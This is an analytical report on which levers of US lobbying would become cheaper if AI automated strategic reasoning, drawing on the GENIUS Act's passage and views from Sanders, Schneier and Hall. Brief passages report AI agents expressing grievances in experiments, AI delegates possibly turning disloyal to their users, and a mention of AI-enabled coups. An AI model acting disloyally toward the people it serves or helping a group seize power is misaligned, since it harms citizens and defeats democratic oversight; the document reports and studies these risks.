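# Which levers of political influence would become cheap if strategic reasoning were automated

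## How legislation is influenced, and what automating strategy would mean

Lobbying is an attempt by people outside a legislature to shape the laws it passes. In the United States it is a legal, regulated business, worth about $4 billion at the federal level when Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi studied it in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). Lobbyists supply facts and draft text, choose which legislators to approach, get meetings with them, steer campaign money, maintain relationships and track the legislative calendar. Part of this work is skilled thinking, which AI systems can increasingly do. The rest depends on donations, long friendships and legislators' time, none of which would become more plentiful if analysis became cheaper.

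### One bill, from draft to signature

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed against another asset, usually the US dollar. The GENIUS Act, the US law on stablecoin issuers, went from published draft to signature in a little over nine months.

The law firm Davis Polk's *A stablecoin bill is first out of the gate* traces the bill's text to an earlier House bill (2023), a Senate bill (spring 2024) and a discussion draft by Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican. Hagerty's office released the draft with *Hagerty Releases Discussion Draft of Comprehensive Stablecoin Legislation* (2024). Discussion drafts invite comment, and outsiders responded, including the Milken Institute, a think tank. Its letter, *Clarity for Payment Stablecoins Act Discussion Draft*, opened with thanks and put the size of the dollar stablecoin market at $176.46 billion.

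Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. Members usually put their proposals into statutory language with help from nonpartisan attorneys in each chamber's Legislative Counsel office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). But an outsider can hand the member a finished text first. Wording is probably easiest to change at this stage, because nobody has yet voted on it or defended it in public.

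Hagerty introduced the GENIUS Act on 4 February 2025. A new bill normally goes to a committee, which receives far more bills than it can work on. The chair decides which of them get a hearing, where invited witnesses speak and answer questions, or a markup, where members vote on amendments. The chair of the Banking Committee, Tim Scott, was a cosponsor of this bill. In March the committee considered 40 amendments in three hours and approved the bill 18–6, with five Democrats in favour, according to the office of the Senate Republican Leader, John Thune. Committees rarely hold a markup on a bill they expect to fail, so an outsider who wants a change generally has to reach the chair or a friendly member before the meeting starts.

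The bill met more resistance on the Senate floor. Most Senate business needs cloture, a vote to end debate that takes three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators. Hagerty introduced a reworked text on 1 May, and it went onto the Senate's calendar without going through committee again. But nine Democrats who had backed the bill withdrew their support, including four who had voted for it in March, according to *GENIUS Act Momentum Meets Resistance*, by the law firm Paul Hastings. The official bill record on GovInfo (2025) shows that the first cloture vote failed 48–49 on 8 May, twelve votes short, and the second passed 66–32 on 19 May. Negotiators had gone back to the text between the votes, at one point working through the night.

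Thune had promised Democrats an open round of floor amendments in return for their votes on cloture. He dropped the promise once he had the votes, as White reports in *Issue 86* of the newsletter Citation Needed, and Democrats could not force votes on proposals such as limits on President Trump's profits from stablecoins. The Senate passed the bill 68–30 on 17 June. House leaders then brought it up under a closed rule, which allows no floor amendments. The House adopted that rule 217–212 and passed the bill the next day, 308–122. Trump signed it on 18 July 2025.

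The ways outsiders could influence the bill changed as it moved through Congress. In the autumn of 2024, a good letter might have altered a definition. In May, the outcome depended on what a dozen senators wanted. By July, a request for new wording had almost no chance, but anyone who wanted to delay the bill could still try to influence the vote on the rule, which passed by a margin of five. Much of this is specific to the US Senate, whose rules give individual members unusual leverage. In a parliament where a disciplined majority can pass what it likes, probably fewer members are worth persuading, and ministers and party leaders matter more.

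### Who lobbies, and what they do all day

American disclosure records separate in-house lobbyists, who work for the company or group they represent, from external lobbyists, who work for a firm that clients hire. Bertrand and colleagues counted about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008, about 40 percent of them in-house. The law requires people to register only if they spend more than a fifth of their working time on lobbying and make more than one lobbying contact in a quarter. A strategist who plans a campaign but never speaks to a legislator can stay off the register, so these counts omit some of the people who do the planning.

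In-house staff often monitor Congress, flag what might affect their employer, and call in an outside lobbying firm when somebody has to act. Most of those firms are very small. Groll and Ellis (2016), in *Repeated Lobbying by Commercial Lobbyists and Special Interests*, report that among 1,554 firms in 2012–13, the median had two employees, four clients and revenues of $180,000, while the largest had 239 employees. In a two-person firm, the same person reads the bill, decides what to do about it and makes the phone call, and the accounts don't list the cost of strategy separately.

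Trade associations lobby for a whole industry. Five banking and financial groups, including the American Bankers Association, focused on whether the GENIUS Act would let stablecoins pay interest. Banks feared that if it did, customers would move their deposits into stablecoins. The banking lobby argued against allowing it, and the law generally bars issuers from paying interest. American Banker's *Bank trades take aim at stablecoin interest 'loophole'* reports that after the act was signed, the groups objected that the ban did not cover exchanges, which could offer customers something that looked much like interest.

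Finally, advocacy groups argue for a cause or for donors who prefer to stay out of public view. Under US tax law, many are 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisations, which may lobby and need not disclose who funds them. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026) describes such groups on both sides of the current fight over AI regulation. It also reports that eight large technology firms spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

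A large part of a lobbyist's job is reading and working things out. Hillier's list is a fair guide to the daily tasks. Lobbyists write policy briefs for congressional staff, suggest changes to technical definitions and sometimes draft whole provisions. They also tell clients which members are sympathetic, which committees look promising and which rival companies to guard against. Groll and Ellis, citing a 2013 book by Anthony Nownes, report that lobbyists spend more than 40 percent of their working time monitoring government, researching its proposals and watching other lobbyists.

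### Six levers

It helps to divide what these people use into six inputs, or levers.

*Information* is the facts, analysis, draft wording and political intelligence that a legislator can use. For example, before a cloture vote on the GENIUS Act, the Crypto Council for Innovation, a trade group, sent senators a letter (*CCI GENIUS Act Statement*) answering objections that Democratic committee staff had raised against the latest draft.

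*Targeting* means choosing whom to spend effort on. After the failed vote of 8 May, a lobbyist for the bill had little reason to visit its firm supporters or opponents. The obvious people to start with were the nine Democrats who had publicly withdrawn, and the four of them who had once voted yes were perhaps the best targets.

*Access* means getting a legislator's or senior aide's time and attention for a request. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Seek to Knock Out Crypto's Incentives for Stablecoin Users* reports that a group of Democratic senators arranged to meet crypto executives when the industry's next bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Most people with an opinion on that bill did not get such a meeting.

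The *money* lever consists of campaign contributions and election spending. It excludes lobbyists' fees, which are a cost of using the other levers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill*, Hagerty received $98,000 from crypto executives in 2023 and 2024, and his cosponsors Cynthia Lummis and Tim Scott received $85,300 and $64,700.

*Relationships* are the familiarity and trust that people build up by working together. Hillier writes that 73 percent of Meta's 89 in-house lobbyists had previously worked on Capitol Hill. This movement between government posts and lobbying jobs is usually called the revolving door. Relationships often produce access, but a large employer in a senator's state can get a meeting without knowing anyone in the office.

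*Timing* means acting while a decision is still open. In the spring of 2025, a large tax bill threatened to take up the Senate's attention. In *Does the Senate Have Time for GENIUS?*, Brogan Law found that many lobbyists and staff worried the Senate would not get to the stablecoin bill in time. Its supporters could have had enough votes and still run out of time to pass it.

These inputs can reach a legislator indirectly. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with experts about how AI companies influence American policy. Agenda-setting, which is influence over what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Ten raised the industry's influence on academics, whose work policymakers then read. A company that funds a university centre, for example, is using money to produce information through academics.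 The six levers describe such a case adequately, but counting only meetings and donations would miss it.

### What strategic reasoning is

Strategic reasoning is working out what to ask for, from whom, with which argument, and when, given how others will respond. Anticipating those responses is the hard part. After the vote of 8 May, supporters of the GENIUS Act had to find changes that would win at least twelve more votes before the tax bill took up the floor time. Each concession altered what others would do, so the changes also had to keep the Republicans they already had and avoid giving the banks a reason to fight.

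Sometimes the best strategy is to keep quiet. The American Bankers Association and the community banks' association wrote to lawmakers about interest on stablecoins, while groups that mainly represent the largest banks avoided criticising the crypto bills, which were priorities of the administration. American Banker reported this restraint but not the reasoning behind it. Presumably, an industry that needs things from an administration is selective about when to oppose it.

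Automating strategy is different from mass text generation and voter persuasion, two other uses of AI that people often confuse it with. AI can write ten thousand letters to Congress in ten thousand different voices, but writing was rarely the hard part. Somebody still has to decide what the letters should ask for, which offices should get them, and whether so much mail will persuade an aide or annoy one. Voter persuasion targets millions of people and gets its result on election day, whereas most lobbying targets a few dozen legislators and their staff.

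Election money is close to that second line. White quotes a message that the crypto investor Avichal Garg sent to a private group chat about the GENIUS Act: "If Dems bail on this [bill], they will get 0 dollars going forward." The threat depends on the belief that money wins votes, but it can sway a senator without changing any voter's mind. Deciding whom to threaten and whether a threat will backfire is strategic reasoning, whereas making the advertisements takes different skills.

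### A test for cheapness

A simple calculation shows how much cheaper an influence effort could get. Set its present cost at 1. Let *s* be the share of that cost which pays for thinking, so that everything else costs 1 − *s*. If thinking becomes *k* times cheaper, the bill for thinking falls from *s* to *s*/*k* and the rest stays put:

new cost ÷ old cost = (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a computer program. If thinking makes up 40 percent of the cost and becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls to 64 percent of what it was. If thinking became free, the total would still be 60 percent. If thinking makes up 80 percent of the cost, the same two changes bring the total down to 28 percent and 20 percent.

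| Share of cost that pays for thinking (*s*) | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.604 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.208 | 0.20 |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Once thinking is ten times cheaper, further progress in AI adds little if thinking makes up 0.4 of a campaign's original cost, because making it free would save only another four percent of that cost. The size of that share matters much more. If thinking were free, a fixed budget would pay for 1.7 times as many campaigns at a share of 0.4, and five times as many at 0.8.

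The calculation can also be applied to a single lever. A lever is cognition-limited when the cost of skilled thinking is the main limit on its supply, which means a share close to 1 in the formula. Reading a long bill for hidden problems seems to be cognition-limited. A campaign contribution is at the other end, because placing $5,000 well takes some thought, but the donor still has to give the $5,000.

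Nownes's figure of 40 percent of working time is a poor measure of *s*, because a share of time is not the same as a share of cost. Clients may be paying for something other than the hours, such as a lobbyist's acquaintance with the right senator, which would make the true share smaller. But the figure also leaves out the thought that goes into drafting and preparing for meetings, which would make the true share larger.

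A more basic problem with the formula is that it assumes every campaign would need the same meetings, donations and phone calls as before, and that only the thinking would cost less. In practice, cheaper thinking may replace some of those other inputs. If better targeting let a campaign cut its non-thinking costs by a third, the 0.64 in the first example would fall to 0.44, well below the supposed floor of 0.6.

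Cheap strategic analysis may also make new tactics possible. The crypto industry's next bill ran to more than 600 pages. A trade association that cannot afford to work out how each page would affect each of its members doesn't do that work, so its budget shows no spending on it. Any formula that starts from present costs will therefore miss the change when the work becomes affordable.

The third complication works in the opposite direction, because some of the remaining inputs complement thinking and become more valuable as it gets cheaper. In Groll and Ellis's model the scarce resource is policymakers' time, which lobbyists' use of AI would not increase. If many more groups arrived with well-prepared requests, they would bid against one another for the same half-hours. In the first example, the price of everything other than thinking would have to rise by 60 percent to wipe out the saving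 completely (0.6 × 1.6 + 0.04 = 1). Whether prices would rise that far is an empirical question. The formula is best used for a first sorting of the levers, with these three corrections in mind for each.

### Cheap, effective and expensive are different things

Making a lever cheaper to use does not guarantee that using it will change what the legislature does. Heavy use of a lever does not prove that it is effective, either.

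The crypto industry's push for the Clarity Act is a good example. The bill, which followed the GENIUS Act and was much broader, would have divided oversight of crypto markets between two federal regulators. Businesses and advocacy groups linked to the industry spent at least $14.6 million in 2025 on lobbyists for this and related bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto industry spent tens of millions influencing now-delayed cryptocurrency regulations*. Fairshake, the industry's main election fund, had raised $193 million for the 2026 midterms. President Trump backed the bill, but it failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026 after solid Democratic opposition, as NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, describes the result as a devastating blow to a once-formidable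 political machine.

That may be too strong, because a version of the Clarity bill had passed the House in 2025 with nearly 80 Democratic votes, and nobody can observe how either chamber would have voted without the money. The GENIUS Act is also weak evidence for the opposite view. Seven crypto firms spent over $2 million lobbying on it and it became law, but the president and a Senate majority already wanted it. The Clarity vote does show that a very well-funded industry can pull several levers hard and still lose.

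Price is also misleading, but for a different reason. A high price shows that an input is in demand and hard to get more of, but not how much it contributes to the outcome. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists with connections and lobbyists with expertise both earn more than average, but that the reward for connections is more consistent. They concluded that connections are the scarcer resource. If expertise were in short supply, specialists' earnings should jump when an issue suddenly gets busy in Congress. The researchers found no evidence of such a jump. Instead, lobbyists who were not specialists started working on the issue.

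This evidence fits two explanations equally well. Expertise may hardly matter, or it may matter a great deal but be cheap because it is easy to find. In the first case, automating it would change little, but in the second it could change a lot, even though the saving in lobbyists' fees would be small.

The interest ban in the GENIUS Act makes the second reading plausible, at least for drafting. *The Anticompetitive Effects of Closing the GENIUS Act's Rewards "Loophole"*, in the University of Miami's business law review, explains that the ban applies to issuers but not intermediaries, so exchanges and payment apps can still reward customers who hold the tokens. A clause that also named the exchanges would have taken a competent lawyer an afternoon to draft. The banks' associations thought its absence put deposits at risk across the whole industry, and they prepared a public campaign to get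 it into the next bill.

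## Three views of what cheap strategy would change

Spotting the missing clause in the GENIUS Act took legal skill, but getting it fixed would take senators willing to listen to the banks. Writers on automating political strategy disagree about which is scarcer. The scarce-strategy view is that good strategists are scarce, so anyone who could automate their work would gain a great deal of influence. The scarce-access view is that access, trust and money are scarce, so cheap analysis would mostly help whoever already has them. The levelling view, which is more hopeful, is that cheap strategy would spread influence to people who could never hire a lobbyist. These views overlap, and some writers have held more than one.

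### Strategists are few and expensive

In three essays in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that political strategy is scarce. The first essay ran in the New York Times, and Schneier (2023) reposted it as *AI and Political Lobbying*. Sanders and Schneier were more worried about software that could work out where to send letters than about floods of machine-written letters and comments, which worried many people at the time. They pointed out that such floods were not new. In 2019, a Harvard undergraduate had used a text generator to send the government 1,001 comments on a question about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

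Their argument begins with the supply of lobbyists. The best ones have spent decades learning how to get a particular result out of a legislature. Few people have that experience, so it is expensive. Software could, at least in theory, do the same work faster and for much less money.

Such software would start by mapping who influences whom in politics. For example, it could identify the member of Congress with the most leverage over corporate taxation. Like human lobbyists, it would then change targets as a bill advanced, moving from undecided committee members to members of the majority party before a floor vote.

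The map would also show weak points. Sanders and Schneier imagine a member who has a lot of influence with party leaders but a low public profile, so few lobbyists compete for the member's attention. The software could identify which interest group or super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) most influences the member's public positions, and might estimate how large a donation would win that group's support. The member could then hear the client's argument from a trusted ally, and the client would never have to ask for a meeting.

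Finally, a language model would write a message suited to each person. A persuasive letter still has to reach the right senator to have any effect. Sanders and Schneier thought that earlier systems had lacked this targeting, and that the danger came from combining it with automated writing.

*How AI Could Write Our Laws*, the March essay on Schneier's site, is more technical. It describes a three-part system that would draft small changes to legal text, estimate what each was worth to a client, and plan how to get the best ones adopted. The planner would treat politics as a graph, with legislators, lobbyists and agencies as nodes and the relationships between them as edges. Information and money travel along the edges, and a model can learn from past cases how they change the positions of the people they reach. The planner could then calculate, for example, the chance that a contribution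 of a given size flips a legislator's vote on an amendment. A well-paid human team can take days or weeks to produce and analyse alternative amendments, which Sanders and Schneier expected AI to do almost instantly. They described full-scale use of such tools as "theoretical, but plausible", but the researcher John Nay had already used language models to pick out bills that mattered to a company and draft letters to their sponsors.

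The next step in the argument is that automation could let lobbyists and donors operate at a larger scale. Lobbying firms tend to work in one state because law, procedure and political structure differ so much between states. Software that could handle these differences could work in every legislature at once, or try to place a client's text in every bill moving through Congress. Winning a state or local seat costs tens of thousands of dollars on average, compared with millions for a seat in Congress, so a single donor can have a lot of influence in state and local politics. But the donor has to keep track of thousands of small races and know which ones matter. If AI could do this, the same fortune could buy more influence.

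Speed also matters because opinions about a new issue can harden quickly. The Belfer Center's February essay, *We Don’t Need to Reinvent our Democracy to Save it from AI*, adds that AI might find tactics that human experts would not recognise, and use them before anyone could respond. Sanders and Schneier concluded from this that if a group used AI to gain control over legislation, it could also write the laws that govern AI, so the usual remedy of passing a law might fail.

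Since then, AI has become much better at finding weaknesses in software. Schneier's 2026 blog entries on language models discuss Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws without expert guidance, including flaws that thousands of developers had missed. Schneier expected AI to expose similar flaws in "all sorts of other systems of rules". Law is one such system, and a loophole is like a software flaw because both let someone follow the rules while defeating their purpose. The comparison works better for finding loopholes than for getting them enacted. A program that attacks software can try thousands of times and see immediately what worked, while a lobbyist usually gets one attempt at a bill and may never learn why it failed.

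#### What Sanders and Schneier conceded

Sanders and Schneier wrote in their January essay that even the best strategy needs insiders "who can walk the halls of the legislature", and money, which humans would have to supply for the foreseeable future. They repeated this in their March essay, where they expected AI to put some political strategists out of work, but not the former members of Congress and other insiders who earn the most. They saw a possible benefit for people who cannot afford a lobbyist, since anyone could use such software. But they thought the largest institutions would probably use it best, and that it would make powerful people more powerful.

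This forecast is close to the scarce-access view, but the two differ on how much would change. A large company may have twenty lobbyists and a generous budget but use them badly, because it tracks only some of the bills that affect it and approaches the wrong legislators. Cheap strategy would make that company's existing contacts and money far more effective. A company that already uses them well would save some fees and get roughly the same laws as before.

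The linguist Emily Bender criticised the January essay when it came out. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna have since discussed a later article by Sanders and Schneier, on good uses of AI in democracies, in *This is What Algo-cracy Looks Like*, an episode of their podcast (Hanna and Bender, 2025). They object that the article uses one name for quite different technologies. One of its examples is a tool from the California news organisation CalMatters that flags legislators who suddenly vote against a donor's interests. CalMatters' chief executive had said that the tool was not generative AI, and Bender called it statistical analysis that looks for outliers.

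The same objection applies to the system in the March 2023 essay, which would combine a language model with an economic forecast and a model of political networks. Language models' progress in writing doesn't show that the forecast or the network model will work. But they can now do a good deal of analysis themselves, so the three parts are less separate than they were in 2023.

Hanna and Bender also complained that writing about AI and democracy ignores power. They were discussing an op-ed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his colleague Andrew Sorota. If lobbyists have too much influence, Hanna asked, why not limit lobbying and election money directly? Sanders and Schneier would probably agree with much of this, since their February essay recommends contribution limits, more disclosure, and paid leave so that ordinary people can testify before their legislatures.

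### Cheap analysis makes access more valuable

Few authors have argued the scarce-access view in full. The version here is assembled from lobbying research, most of which is not about AI, and from remarks by sceptics who compare AI with the technical advisers governments already have.

Its main argument is that access complements thinking. If a good case is useful only when a legislator hears it, people will be willing to pay more to be heard when good cases become cheaper to make.

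For example, suppose a senator has time for two meetings about a bill, and three companies want one. A meeting with a well-prepared case would be worth $100,000 to company A, $90,000 to company B and $80,000 to company C. Preparing the case costs each company $60,000. C would therefore pay up to $20,000 to get a meeting, so A and B must each pay at least $20,000 to keep C out. A and B then spend $80,000 each in total.

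If AI cuts the cost of preparation to $6,000, C would pay up to $74,000 for a meeting. A and B have to match that, so each again spends $80,000 in total. The same two companies get the meetings, and the only change is that $54,000 of each company's spending goes to whoever can arrange the meeting instead of to analysts.

Legislators aren't allowed to sell meetings, so in practice the payment would go to a lobbyist whose calls the senator returns, or take the form of donations and favours. The example also assumes that the number of meetings is fixed, but an office that used AI to get through its paperwork might hold more of them. And it assumes that nothing can replace a meeting. If a good memo to an aide worked as well, C would send the memo and stop bidding, and the price of a meeting would fall.

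Some of the lobbying research fits this picture. In the best-known evidence, Bertrand and colleagues conclude that connections are scarcer than expertise, and Groll and Ellis built their model around the shortage of policymakers' time. More recently, *Investing in Political Expertise* (Hall and Sun, 2026) measured how many people companies employ to think about politics. It used the text of more than 100,000 job listings to classify the roles of about 100 million workers, and found more than 250,000 people in policy jobs in the United States. Corporate policy teams were very roughly 13 times larger than lobbying teams on average, and had grown relative to them over two decades. Hall and Sun conclude that policy staff and lobbyists appear to be complements.

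If companies already have thirteen people thinking about policy for each one who lobbies, they may have enough analysis, and might gain much more from another person whom a committee chair trusts than from another analyst. But the same ratio could support Sanders and Schneier. Companies may employ so many analysts because good strategy takes a lot of work, in which case automating it would save much of that work and let them do far more. The two kinds of staff grow together, but this doesn't prove that cheaper analysis would raise the demand for lobbyists, because a threatening bill gives a company a reason to hire both.

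The sceptics' argument concerns influence over decision-makers. In an online discussion of whether powerful AI systems would be extremely persuasive, one sceptic expected them to be in much the same position as today's technical advisers. These advisers are often biased and tend to exaggerate threats from their own field. They have quite a bit of influence, but nobody would call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have coped with them. The sceptic allowed for one important exception, which is that politicians might have to defer to AI on almost everything if events became too complicated for them to follow, even with help from advisers who disagreed with one another.

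Cody Rushing, whose essay had started the discussion, replied that AI would have more reach than any human adviser. It would act as an executive assistant as well as an expert, and would come between decision-makers and much of what they read, for example by summarising documents. Politicians would come to trust it because it had been right before. This objection is serious, but it mainly concerns systems that politicians choose for themselves. A lobbyist's AI starts without that trust, since a senator's aide who receives an excellent analysis of stablecoin interest from a bank still knows who sent it.

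Supporters of the scarce-access view can also point out that AI companies are spending more on lobbyists and donations, even though they have the best AI systems, know how to use them, and so should be the first to replace both with analysis. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers and a few leading executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received a record sum of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that lobbying spending rose sharply again in the third quarter of 2026.

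These figures are good evidence that AI has not yet made donors and well-connected lobbyists unnecessary, but they don't show that AI makes them more valuable. Regulation was becoming more likely over the same period, which gave the industry more reason to spend on every lever. Spending might have risen even faster without AI.

### Strategy for people who could never hire a lobbyist

The third assumption in the example of the three companies is that everybody pays the same for preparation. Outsiders actually pay much more. Suppose a tenants' association and a property company both want a senator's last free meeting, which is worth $100,000 to the tenants and $90,000 to the company. The company has its own policy staff and can prepare for $30,000, but the tenants would have to pay a lobbying firm $95,000 to start from nothing. That leaves the tenants at most $5,000 to spend on getting the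 meeting, against the company's $60,000. If AI brings the cost of preparation down to $6,000 for both, the tenants can spend up to $94,000 and the company only $84,000, so the meeting goes to the tenants instead, even though access is as scarce as before.

This is roughly the levelling view. The example's weak point is that the tenants may not have $94,000. A meeting can be worth $100,000 to a thousand tenants together even if none of them is willing to organise collecting the money. Someone has to notice that the bill matters, find the other people it affects and persuade them to act.

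Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford who co-wrote the research on policy teams, thinks AI could help with this problem. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay from Free Systems, the research lab he founded, compares AI to the printing press. Printing made information easier to get, and AI can also find the relevant information, analyse it and help people understand it. Hall uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see the world more accurately, understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively. He doesn't expect these tools to settle conflicts over values, which no amount of intelligence can remove. He discloses consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto, which both have an interest in how governments regulate technology.

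Hall divides the project into three layers. The information layer would make voters and governments better informed. As a precedent, he cites Snyder and Strömberg's study of US newspaper coverage. It found that where newspapers covered politics more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less along party lines, and their legislators worked harder.

The representation layer matters more for lobbying. Most people don't have time to follow what their representatives do, which leaves those representatives free to make deals with special interests or to be lazy. Hall proposes an AI delegate for each citizen, which could monitor council meetings, flag decisions that affect the citizen, file comments on proposed regulations and track what elected officials do between elections. In an interview for *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), he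 describes a "digital twin" that shares its owner's views and watches politics for them. He argues that a small and rather extreme minority willing to spend the time now tends to dominate school boards and primary elections.

If this worked, lobbying would become harder for a reason missing from the other two views. A narrow interest often wins because nobody on the other side is paying attention. A tax break worth $50 million to one company might cost each taxpayer thirty cents, and no taxpayer will read a bill to save thirty cents. A delegate that reads every bill would notice the tax break.

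#### The conditions Hall attaches

Hall thinks AI can give everyone this kind of help "if we shape it right", and much of the essay is about what could go wrong.

Some of the conditions concern the quality of the advice. His lab found that AI models in Japan recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-wing views, apparently because the major newspapers had blocked AI models from their articles while the party's newspaper had an open archive. Delegates would therefore need better tests of political bias and access to good journalism.

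Delegates would also have to remain loyal. In one experiment, the lab gave AI agents repetitive, thankless work, and they began to express Marxist grievances. In another, Hall had an AI system recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals. Its recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily reverse them. That would be a serious weakness in politics, where people word bills partly to make them sound harmless.

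The hardest condition to meet may be ownership, because AI companies control the systems the delegates would run on and can change them at any time. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told a delegate to file a complaint against the company that built it. He wants companies to have something like a fiduciary duty to the user, the kind of legal loyalty a trustee owes, and technical safeguards that would reveal any breach.

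The governance layer consists of rules for the companies themselves. Several have published documents about how their models should behave, but Hall regards these as memos from enlightened leaders, because the companies can rewrite them. He proposes something like a constitutional convention, where companies, researchers, civil society and governments would negotiate binding limits. A company might also promise to accept outside review, including a power to halt its work, once its competitors agreed to the same terms. Hall admits that companies have weak incentives to give up power. He thinks competition, public demand and the threat of legislation are all still too weak to make them do it.

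That creates a circular problem for the levelling view. Ordinary people need trustworthy delegates to gain influence over legislation, but they may not get such delegates unless they already have that influence. Meanwhile, the companies that would have to accept the limits are spending heavily on politics. People have won reforms against well-funded industries before, so the problem can be overcome, but not by cheap strategy alone.

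Commenters on Free Systems raised further objections. One asked who would pay for political superintelligence, recalling that social media had also inspired high hopes before its business model became clear. Another expected politicians to ban any AI that represented voters too well. The replies agreed that business models would be crucial and that governments and companies might shut down AI delegates they disliked.

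A reader of Schneier's blog raised another difficulty in 2023. The reader had heard in advocacy training that a petition signature is worth a tenth of an emailed form letter, which is worth a tenth of an individually written one. The exact numbers are probably folklore, but the reasoning is sound. Politicians can infer from a letter that somebody cared enough to write it. If a million delegates can write a million thoughtful letters for free, each letter is much weaker evidence that somebody cared. Delegates would still be useful for tracking what a legislature is doing, but they might have to get their owners to turn up in person.

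Sanders and Schneier have moved some way towards the levelling view. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, they argue that a system which learns a person's views could make government more representative, but warn that people might lose their democratic instincts if they hand over too much. Others hope watchdogs will help. In a 2024 talk summarised in mySociety's *Can robots lobby*, Ben Worthy of Birkbeck College asked whether AI would strengthen the people who monitor lobbying as well as the lobbyists. Worthy's approach needs only a few well-equipped organisations, so it avoids some of the difficulties of giving everyone a delegate.

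### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how much a shortage of strategic thinking limits people's use of each of the six levers. It may be the main limit for some and unimportant for others. For each case, the table lists what should happen as AI gets cheaper and better. The connection premium in the table is the extra fee clients pay for a lobbyist with ties to a relevant legislator.

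| Lever | If thinking was the main limit | If something else was the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Many more groups supply analysis and draft text that legislators use | Legislators receive more text but rely on the same few sources |
| Targeting | Small groups start to find and win over pivotal members | Small groups find the right members but cannot move them |
| Access | Well-prepared strangers get meetings | The same people get meetings as before |
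| Money | Groups get the same results with smaller contributions | Contributions stay as large or grow |
| Relationships | The connection premium falls | The connection premium holds steady or rises |
| Timing | Groups act earlier and win more often | Groups know earlier what is coming but cannot change it |

An experiment could test several rows at once. A foundation could take two hundred small advocacy groups, give a random half of them a very good AI strategist but no money or introductions, and then count each group's meetings and adopted amendments. If the groups with AI did much better, strategic thinking was scarce. If they wrote better memos and nothing else changed, access was probably the problem. Two hundred groups might be enough to detect a large change in meetings but too few to detect a change in legislation, which is rare and depends on many other things.

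Another dispute is whether analysis can replace the other inputs or only makes them more valuable. In Sanders and Schneier's example of the low-profile legislator, it replaces them, because the software finds a route that needs no meeting. The example of the three companies works only if no such route exists. The best evidence would come from comparing similar companies that lobby on the same bill, some of which use AI heavily. The heavy users should spend less than the others on well-connected lobbyists if AI replaces connections, and more if it makes connections more valuable. This comparison also avoids the problem with the AI industry's spending figures, which is that the stakes were rising for everyone.

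Rivals may also cancel each other out. Another reader of Schneier's blog made this point about targeting in January 2023, noting that an opponent can target the same people in the other direction. On a bill with well-funded groups on both sides, better strategy would probably mean more work for everybody and much the same law. Narrow provisions that used to have no organised opposition would therefore be a better test of the three views. If the scarce-strategy view is right, more of these should pass, because groups can find and promote them more easily. If the levelling view is right, fewer should pass, because somebody will now notice and object. Little change would fit the scarce-access view, especially if the winners were still the groups with the best connections.

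Finally, it matters who gets the best systems first. Sanders and Schneier wrote in 2023 that lobbying tools would be available primarily to the richest. Capable chatbots have since become widely available, which supports the levelling view. But the best systems don't always reach everyone at once. Schneier notes that Anthropic held back Mythos from general release because of what it could do to software, and let only a limited number of companies use it. A company could have a good safety reason for such a decision and still give a few organisations a large advantage for months. Writers on AI-enabled coups have examined the extreme case, in which a small group has sole use of far better systems and no longer needs to persuade a legislature.

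Outsiders can measure both the length of the delay and the gap in quality on political tasks. A short delay and a small gap would support the levelling view. If both grew, Sanders and Schneier's original fear would look more justified. Neither would matter much if access is the main constraint, because better lobbying software doesn't give a senator more hours.

It also matters who uses the AI systems available to them. Rødland, Barton and Rasmussen write in *The Role of AI in Lobbying* that little is known about how far interest groups have adopted AI or what difference it makes. They are studying this with a large survey of groups in ten countries, which should also help show whether American experience applies elsewhere. Small groups with few contacts would be the most informative. If they adopt AI as quickly as large groups and begin to meet policymakers more often, Hall's hopes will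 look much more realistic. If they adopt it and still can't get meetings, the argument that access is scarce will be stronger.

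## Information and drafting

Briefing papers, cost estimates and draft clauses are mostly products of skilled thinking, so AI should make them cheaper to produce before it does the same for most other levers of influence. Whether more of them would change laws depends on how legislators use them. Good analysis might change a legislator's mind, but the research so far mostly suggests that it only saves work for legislators who have already decided.

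### Why lobbyists spend their time on friends

Since the early 1960s, studies of Congress have found that lobbyists mostly visit legislators who already agree with them. This is odd if lobbying is persuasion, because these legislators don't need persuading, and equally odd if it is a trade of donations for votes, because donors would be paying for votes they were going to get anyway.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers another explanation. A legislator who wants cleaner air also wants a dozen other things, and her office has too few people to work on them all. A lobbyist for an environmental group can research the problem, draft amendments and find out where other members stand, all for free. The legislator then gets more done on clean air, although nobody has changed her mind. Hall and Deardorff call this help a legislative subsidy.

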